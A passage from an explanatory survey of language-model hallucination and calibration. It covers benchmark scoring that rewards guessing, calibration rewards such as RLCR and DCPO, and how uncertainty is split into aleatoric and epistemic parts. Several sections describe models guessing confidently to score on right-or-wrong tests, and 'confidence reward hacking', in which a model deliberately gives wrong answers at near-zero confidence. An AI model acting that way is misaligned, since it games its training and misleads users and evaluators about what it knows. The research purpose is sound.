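- Possible falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- The facts follow no pattern, so that after training no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

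The first assumption makes the result stronger, since errors in the text would only add to the model's errors. Kalai and colleagues remove the last assumption by extending the theorem to questions and to training text in which some replies are "I don't know". The assumption about patterns limits the result more seriously. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, so the theorem does not predict errors on either. It also does not explain invented article titles very well, because most real articles appear in several places.

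Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample: a system that answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and the theorem does not rule it out because the system says "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in its training text.

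The theorem also defines calibration by how closely the model's probabilities for statements match how often those statements occur in text, whereas the calibration that matters to users is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives each possible date a probability of 1/365 has judged an unknown birthday correctly. It produces a falsehood only if it picks one of those dates at random and states it as fact. It could instead abstain or say that it is guessing, and its confidence would still match its accuracy.

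### Tests on which a guess cannot lose

Later training could teach models to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, is better than abstaining.

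In one study, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. According to IBM's account of the study, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

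Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under the benchmark's marking guide than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

### A penalty for wrong answers

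Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and score as follows:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with confidence 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With confidence 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9, and a threshold of 0 removes it, leaving right-or-wrong scoring.

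Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add them to the benchmarks they already compete on, because a separate test of hallucination would have little effect if nine others still reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a single model can adapt to it and do best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains more often will do best at some thresholds and one that guesses more often will do best at others.

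Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, argues in an IBM article that better benchmarks will not end hallucination and that models will also need tools and separate checks on their output. Soule adds that a model that always says "I don't know" is not useful either. Kalai and colleagues' scoring already addresses this, since a model that always abstains gets no points. They concede that three categories of reply are crude, because some errors do much more harm than others.

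A more basic difficulty is that a model can follow the threshold only if its estimate of p is reasonably accurate. An overconfident model that puts its chances at 0.9 when they are 0.6 will still answer at t = 0.75. The penalty will lower its score without correcting its estimate, so changing how a test is scored helps only if developers change how they train models in response.

The survey of benchmarks shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much guessing it causes. Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because leading developers compete on much the same ones, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience differ widely.

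Experiments that vary the training reward give more direct evidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. On competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE that comes from overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its accuracy improved. As in the coin example, a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on one right response, and on new problems it still concentrates its probability on one response when that response is wrong.

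### Paying for calibration

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence c. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (y − c)²,

which is a point for being right minus the Brier penalty. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

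p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c equals p, so an honest report gives the highest expected reward, p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it is choosing between two answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 of being right. With honest reports, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Claiming certainty about the first would reduce its expected reward to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

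This reward is closely related to the exam with a threshold. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging the exam score over many thresholds produces a reward that favours both honesty and accuracy. RLCR is one such average. An examiner could draw a new threshold t for each question, with density 2(1 − t) so that low thresholds are more common, and count the model's answer only if its confidence c is above t. The average score would then be 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, exactly as in RLCR.

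Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions to vary the evidence. They then tested the copies on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training after pretraining | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
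|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, equal to its error rate. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. Its ECE was lower than before training only because it got more answers right. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on maths problems, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

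Most of this improvement came from the reward, although RLCR also instructs the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model with the ordinary reward, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the discussion from the RLCR model, its ECE rose to 0.09.

The gains carried over only partly to the other sets. ECE there was 0.21, less than half the figure under the ordinary reward, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

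### How a calibration reward can fail

The reward needs to include the point for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that gave an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct, and honestly reported that probability, would earn −0.24 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

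Adding a point for correctness does not always stop a model from earning more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct, reported honestly, earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence close to 0 earns about 0. RLCR has the same problem if developers give the Brier penalty more weight than the point for correctness. Tan and colleagues give exact conditions for a safe reward, and they found that hacking occurred on some questions in practical data sets when those conditions failed.

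Even a safe reward may be hard to optimize. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR noticeably lowered accuracy on competition maths, compared with a reward for right answers only. They argue that this happens because right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. In an overconfident model, a training step that makes right answers more likely therefore also tends to raise confidence, and a step that lowers confidence makes right answers less likely. Their alternative, DCPO, separately rewards the reasoning for correctness and the confidence figure for calibration. Averaged over five maths tests, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

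The loss of accuracy may depend on the setup. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B. Their paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reports an average accuracy on maths tests of 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with the ordinary reward. The p² result does not contradict Ma and colleagues' analysis, because it concerns the best policy that training could reach, while their analysis concerns the direction of individual training steps.

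Wang and colleagues identify a problem that affects all of these methods. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and models initially use very few different confidence figures. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. A model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be correct. Its ECE can still improve if it shifts between a few high figures until they are right on average. Qwen3-8B still showed the hard-easy effect after RLCR had trained it specifically to be calibrated. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

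Their remedy is an extra stage before the reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from examples to use the whole range of confidence figures. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns a confidence figure from every example but learns reasoning only from the right answers, so that it doesn't pick up mistakes. This stage lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, without reducing accuracy.

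*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that right and wrong answers get the same few confidence values after training with RLCR or DCPO. It attributes this partly to writing confidence out as text, because training can then give the model only a single reward. It proposes reading the confidence from the model in a form that training can correct directly.

### What the training changes inside a model

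A model might learn to report its confidence by developing a new ability or by making better use of a signal it already had. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these had happened in a model they had trained with the RLCR reward, which they write in different notation. On five sets of factual questions, the training lowered the model's ECE from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of its wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

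Guo, Gu and colleagues then compared the model's internal activations before and after training, layer by layer, at the point where it writes its confidence. The overall pattern was almost unchanged. The model's token probabilities changed mainly for the digits of the confidence figure and very little for the reasoning. They conclude that the training sharpened a signal that was already there. This fits the earlier evidence that small models' token probabilities are more informative than the confidence they state.

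If so, the training can't add much information that the signal lacks, which would help explain why RLCR's calibration is so much worse on unfamiliar questions. The finding by Yax and colleagues that trained confidence in new subjects mostly tracks output consistency would also help explain this.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to flag uncertainty while it was still reasoning, early enough to look something up. The reward was 5 for a right answer without a flag, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with a flag and −2 for a wrong answer without one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) without a flag and 3.5p with one. As with the exam penalty, this sets a threshold: flagging has the higher expected reward when p is below about 0.57. This training changed the model's later layers much more, which suggests that it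 had to build something new. The share of wrong answers that came with a flag rose from 38.0% to 58.7% on average across six sets of questions, so the model still gave no warning for about four in ten of its errors.

### Developers' written rules

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their own confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

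Right-or-wrong scoring conflicts with this ranking because it gives a confident wrong answer the same score as no answer. The RLCR reward matches the ranking if abstaining earns 0. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.84 at a confidence of 0.6, while a wrong answer earns −0.36 at 0.6 and −1 at full confidence. But the ranking alone doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it has a 60% chance of being right. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which may be very different for a medical question and a pub quiz.

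## Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about one's own knowledge

A system that reports 50% confidence may have all the relevant information, or it may lack a fact it could look up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". People who speak no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would end their uncertainty about the word (it means "head"), but no book can tell them how the coin will land.

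Uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric because it remains even for someone who knows the true probability of heads. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because more knowledge could reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) traces the two terms to two senses of probability that the philosopher Ian Hacking described in 1975. Aleatoric probability is the stable frequency of an event, such as the share of tosses that land heads, and epistemic probability is a degree of belief.

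The source of a system's uncertainty may not matter if the system has to answer immediately, and some Bayesians conclude that one probability is enough. It does matter if the system can wait, decline or gather information. Gruber and colleagues cite an experiment in which a developer could afford labels for only some of the training examples. Labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than labelling random ones, while labelling examples with high aleatoric uncertainty helped little.

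Epistemic uncertainty can have several causes. Suppose a program fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. With few data points, it may be unclear which line fits best, and more data would help. But even the best line would not match the curve, and fixing that would require another kind of model rather than more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count both problems as epistemic.

### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

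The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty starts with a belief about probabilities. Someone about to toss an unfamiliar coin does not know its bias p, the long-run share of tosses that land heads, and may spread their credence over many values of p. For any one value, the entropy of the next toss in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. The standard split is

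H(average p) = average H(p) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next toss. The average of H(p) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty the person expects to still have after learning the bias. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which is how much they expect learning the bias to reduce their uncertainty about the toss.

Suppose one person is certain that the coin is fair, while another considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the person who is certain, the average H(p) is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. For the other person, averaging H(p) over all the biases gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves an epistemic part of about 0.28 bits. If that person then sees five heads in ten tosses, their prediction is still 0.5, but the epistemic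 part falls to about 0.06 bits.

A neural network does not provide a distribution over possible values of p, so researchers often give the same question to several models, called an ensemble, and treat each model's probability as one possible value. If every model outputs 0.5, the epistemic part is 0. If half output 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the epistemic part is 0.53 bits.

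### When only two hypotheses remain

A third person has examined the coin and concluded that it is a trick coin. It either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the two are equally likely.

| Belief about the coin | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Any bias equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always heads or always tails | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

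Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show this in *Position* with the case of a person who has ruled out every hypothesis about a coin except "always heads" and "always tails". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses say it is at its maximum here, because the two disagree completely. By this measure, the person has more epistemic uncertainty than someone who has ruled out no hypotheses. Those who define it by how many hypotheses remain say it is close to its minimum. A third group defines it by how far a case lies from the training data, and the example does not give enough information to apply that definition.

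Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the standard formula on similar grounds, and also question whether total uncertainty is a sum of two parts. The formula can be defended as a narrower measure, of how much there is to gain from learning a coin's bias. One toss of the trick coin reveals everything about the next. With the coin of unknown bias, a first toss of heads raises the probability of heads only to 2/3, and the uncertainty about the next toss falls only from 1 bit to 0.92. Mutual information correctly reflects this difference, but it is a poor measure of how much a person has already learned about the coin.

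Researchers define aleatoric uncertainty in conflicting ways. Some define it as the uncertainty that would remain in the best model of a chosen kind after unlimited data. On that definition, the error from fitting a straight line to a curve is aleatoric. Others count only the uncertainty that no model could remove with the same inputs, which makes the same error epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the choice of definition has practical consequences, because a developer who calls the error irreducible may never try fitting a curve.

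### Coins, digits of pi and unclear questions

Even the uncertainty in a coin toss is hard to classify. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict how it would land better than chance, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric would be epistemic. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about a die, and conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a model and the data available to it. The uncertainty about a fair die is entirely aleatoric if the inputs include nothing about the throw, but not aleatoric at all if they include every relevant physical quantity.

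A distant digit of pi is harder to classify. The definition of pi fixes every digit, so nothing about it is random, and a person who knows the definition has all the data they need and lacks only the computation. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance, because it requires a probability of 1 for everything that follows logically from what a person is certain of. Someone who gives a probability of 0.1 to "this digit is 7" therefore breaks the rules whether or not the digit is 7, even though 0.1 seems sensible.

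Researchers call this logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the algorithm's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. The algorithm meets the paper's standard if, very roughly, no trader who computes reasonably fast and can lose only a limited amount makes unlimited profits from it.

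Suppose the market sells shares that each pay $1 if a particular digit of pi is 7, and the digits are too distant for any trader to compute in time. About one in ten of the known digits is a 7. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at an average profit of about 20 cents each, without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. The algorithm ends up treating the digits much like rolls of a ten-sided die. The standard applies to the long run, so it does not guarantee a sensible price for any given digit on any given day.

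Uncertainty about the digit is epistemic if we define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be reduced. A few lines of computer code would reduce it, but more training examples would not.

Unclear questions cause a different problem. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Georgia, and the chatbot gives equal probability to Tbilisi, the capital of the country, and Atlanta, the capital of the US state. It has 1 bit of uncertainty although it knows both facts. More knowledge of geography would not help, but the user could settle the matter with one word. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize earlier work that called such uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from the question and not from the model, and then proposed to reduce it by asking the user. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment.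 Its expected value is

H(answer | question) − average H(answer | question, clarification),

which is the whole 1 bit in the Georgia example.

On this definition, the same uncertainty can be epistemic while the user is there to ask and aleatoric once the user has left. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two categories do not suit chatbots, and that researchers should work on making models ask follow-up questions and explain why they are unsure. It does seem more useful to determine whether a chatbot should search, compute or ask than to classify its uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric.

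### More concepts than two labels can carry

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the confusion arises because researchers have only two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for four quantities: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how good the prediction is, and how much the data themselves vary. As a result, different papers use the same word for different quantities.

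Researchers often treat the average H(p) in the standard formula as the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, but it is only an estimate of that and can be a bad one. Suppose the coin of unknown bias is fair. The person who considers every bias equally likely calculates an aleatoric part of 0.72 bits and an epistemic part of 0.28 bits. After a million tosses, that person will be almost certain that the coin is fair and will have a total uncertainty of almost exactly 1 bit. The tosses will not have reduced the total by the 0.28 bits that looked reducible, because the person did not know at the start how random the coin was.

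Estimates from real neural networks have a similar problem. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision someone has to make. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the action that is best according to their own beliefs. This gives the variance if the loss is the squared error of a guess, and the entropy if it is log loss. Two people making different decisions may therefore need different measures.

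Their approach gives a clear account of the three beliefs about the coin. Suppose a player loses $10 for guessing the next toss wrong. Under each belief the player expects to lose $5, so the uncertainty is $5. Now suppose the player can watch one toss before guessing:

- If the coin always lands the same way, the expected loss falls to zero.
- If any bias was equally likely, the player should guess that the result will repeat. The chance of this is 2/3, so the expected loss falls to $3.33. Watching unlimited tosses would bring it down to $2.50.
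- If the coin is certainly fair, the expected loss stays at $5.

The player knows what each extra toss is worth without labeling any of the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. But someone has to specify the loss and the data that might arrive, which is difficult for a chatbot that may face any question.

Researchers can still use the older terms despite this criticism if they define them relative to a stated model and set of inputs, as Gruber and colleagues do. Some of the engineers and statisticians whom Kirchhof and colleagues cite go further and use the terms to separate the uncertainties a practitioner intends to reduce from those the practitioner does not. Used that way, the distinction still helps in choosing which examples to label, but it cannot support a claim that some uncertainty is irreducible for everyone.

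### Calibrated but ignorant

A system can be calibrated but uninformative, so calibration alone does not show how much it doesn't know. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads. The predictor is calibrated whether it does this because the coins are fair or because it cannot tell coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails.

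An identity makes this exact. Write X for the input, Y for the outcome and q for the system's prediction. For a perfectly calibrated system,

average entropy of q = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q).

Here H(Y | X) is the irreducible uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the input and knows how outcomes depend on it. The last term is the information about the outcome that is in the input but missing from the prediction. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a short proof. Calibration means that among all cases with the same prediction q, the outcomes are distributed according to q. The average entropy of the predictions therefore equals the uncertainty of someone who sees only the prediction. Someone who sees the whole input can't be more uncertain, because the system computed its prediction from the input. The difference between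 these two uncertainties is the information that the prediction leaves out.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of red coins that always land heads and blue coins that always land tails. A predictor that receives only black-and-white images of the coins assigns heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, so each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who can see colour could predict every toss with certainty, so the whole bit comes from the predictor's missing information. If the coins were fair, the predictor would assign the same probability, but the whole bit would be irreducible.

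Real language models are not perfectly calibrated, so the identity applies to them only approximately. In small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, correcting the calibration removed less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss. Nearly all the rest came from the models' failure to use information in the text. These figures are for predicting the next token, so they measure ignorance about text and not directly about facts.

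To measure the missing information, one has to know the irreducible part, and outside artificial worlds such as those of ProbabilityBench nobody does.

### What one outcome per case cannot teach

A proper scoring rule can train a model to report a probability, but ordinary training data do not contain enough information to train it to report its epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to every scan in a large group that it cannot tell apart. All of the scans may be truly ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly do not. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict, about half the verdicts are "cast" in either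 case, so the two situations produce identical data.

Scoring rules have the same limit. Suppose a learner gives equal credence to a coin bias of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, and developers score it by the average Brier penalty over the two values. If the coin lands heads, the average is (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29, and it is the same for tails. A learner that falsely claims to be certain that the bias is 0.5 gets a better score, with a penalty of 0.25. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that with losses of this kind, the best report for a coin is always complete certainty that its bias equals the share of heads seen so far, however many tosses the learner has seen. Developers can add a penalty for beliefs that are too concentrated, but then the reported uncertainty depends on the size of the penalty they choose.

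*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the negative result to almost any sensible loss, proving that no loss in two broad classes makes an honest report of such a belief the best one. The classes do not quite cover every possible loss, but the coin shows why a way around the problem is unlikely. The person who is certain that the coin is fair and the person who considers every bias equally likely both expect heads with probability 0.5, so they expect the same score from any given report on a single toss. No rule can therefore make a different report uniquely best for each of them.

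Bengs and colleagues conclude that a system can estimate its epistemic uncertainty only by starting from a prior, and that the estimate partly depends on that prior. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth because it describes the learner rather than the data.

### Two outcomes per case

With a second doctor's verdict on each X-ray, we can distinguish truly ambiguous scans from an even mix of clear cases, which we cannot do with single verdicts. If the scans are truly ambiguous, two doctors who judge independently will disagree about half the time. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, the doctors will always agree.

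Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. Their model predicts two independent answers to the same question, and sees one of them before it predicts the other. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's answer, so any improvement in the prediction reveals missing knowledge. For an answer y, they calculate

p(y) × (p(y | y already seen once) − p(y)).

Uncertainty about a coin's bias can be measured by multiplying the model's probability of heads by how much seeing one head raises that probability. For a coin known to be fair, the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If every bias is equally likely, it is 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2), or about 0.083. If the coin always lands the same way but which way is unknown, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For a calibrated model, these figures equal the variance of the true probability among the cases that the model cannot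 distinguish. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs of answers always gives this variance correctly.

The method also works when an answer can be worded in many ways. When asked for a distant digit of pi, a model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because the reply could just as well be "It's an odd number". Seeing an expert's reply would help the model predict the digit only if it had not already learned it.

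Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the idea to any number of answers per question. They call a model higher-order calibrated if the range of probabilities it considers possible matches the range of true probabilities among the cases where it makes that prediction. The aleatoric part of the entropy formula is then correct on average over those cases. With k answers per question, a model can come close to this standard, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two answers are enough if the formula uses p(1 − p), the uncertainty measure that goes with the Brier score, instead of entropy.

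This does not contradict the results of Bengs and colleagues, which concern scores based on one outcome. It also relies on a narrower idea of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the true probability varies within a group of similar-looking scans. That variation is a fact about the world, so it has a ground truth.

The guarantee applies to the group, not to any single scan. It also requires a second independent answer, which is easy to get when experts label images or when a small model learns from a larger one, but not when the answer is a patient's outcome, which happens only once. If two doctors learned the same mistake at medical school, their agreement will make a wrong answer look certain.

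### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Most training text offers only one continuation of each passage, so researchers who study language models usually rely on ensembles. But an ensemble's members can agree either because they have all learned the right answer or because they share a limitation. Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on plenty of data from a pattern too detailed for its members to fit. The members settled on nearly the same wrong probabilities, and their agreement made them look certain.

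Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how large this problem is in language models. They start from the equation

average avoidable loss of the members = spread + avoidable loss of the ensemble.

The spread is the reduction in log loss from combining the members' predictions into one. It is zero when the members agree, and the researchers call it the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The combined prediction's remaining loss is invisible, because it does not show up as disagreement between the members. If the true probability of a word is 0.9 and every member assigns it 0.6, the whole error is invisible.

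They made 72 comparisons between public models of similar size and added 35 settings of their own small models. Both parts of the uncertainty shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster, so ensembles capture a larger share of what remains. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part (the spread) by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. If 10% of the uncertainty were visible in the smaller models, about 14% would be visible in the larger ones.

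The exact share depends on the irreducible loss of text, which nobody knows. The researchers tried a range of plausible values, and at some of them the visible share grew only slowly. There is separate evidence that disagreement becomes more useful with size. Among the larger public models, it was a better guide to where a model's predictions were poor than the entropy of a single model or a probe of its activations. (The researchers judged which predictions were poor by comparing them with those of a larger model.)

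Training several large models from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the alternatives that use less lose much of the disagreement between models. One alternative is to train a single model part of the way, then make copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Splitting halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and splitting with a tenth of the training left removes about 82%. Another is to train several small add-ons to one finished model, a method called LoRA. In tests, this reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with full copies made at the same point. Rewarding the models for disagreeing did not help either, because it increased disagreement mainly by making each model worse.

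### Comparing a model with its rivals

Models from different companies share less of their training than copies of one model do. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to catch errors that a model repeats every time, which asking it the same question again cannot reveal. Their method, developed mainly at MIT, needs only the text of the answers. It measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers of other models. The uncertainty they call epistemic is the difference:

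epistemic = similarity within the model − similarity to other models.

Suppose a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while three of four other models answer Canberra and the fourth answers Sydney. If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the similarity among the model's own answers is 1 and their similarity to the other models' answers is 0.25. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.75, even though the model's answer never changes.

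Hamidieh and colleagues add this to a measure of how much the model's own answers vary, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. That label is questionable, because answers can vary even when the fact in question is fixed. For example, a model may give a different birthday for the same person each time because it has not learned the date. The sum can still be useful even if the label is wrong.

They tested it on ten kinds of task with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. To keep the comparison fair, both measures used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for the combined measure and all ten from one model for the ordinary one. On average, the combined measure was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on every task, and the largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o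 and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Other models were most informative when the first model's answers were most consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. Some earlier methods used other models only when the first model's answers varied, so they would have missed these errors.

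Disagreement between models is a poor signal when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of one article can have little in common, and disagreement alone did badly on a summarizing task. It is also misleading when only one model gets a question right, because the other models' mistakes count against the right answer. Disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right.

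The gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When the models declined the 20% of questions with the highest combined uncertainty, they got 73% of the rest right, compared with 75% when they declined questions based only on the variation in their own answers. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the variety of valid answers. Shared errors may be another reason, since models that learned from much the same text could have picked up the same misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement between models will understate their uncertainty if they have similar training data.

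## What can be guaranteed about calibration

Comparing a model with other models can reveal some of its errors, but not those they all share. A proof that a system's confidence will match its accuracy would be a stronger safeguard. Mathematicians have proved several such results, but some depend on assumptions about the data, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can achieve the calibration that the others guarantee.

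### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

The theorem at the centre of Dawid's 1982 paper is about a coherent forecaster, whose credences obey the laws of probability and who learns by Bayes' rule. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then finds out whether it rained. A critic picks out some of the days for a test, such as all Mondays or all days with a forecast near 30%. The critic may use anything the forecaster knew at the time of the forecast, but not the next day's weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, if the number of test days grows without limit,

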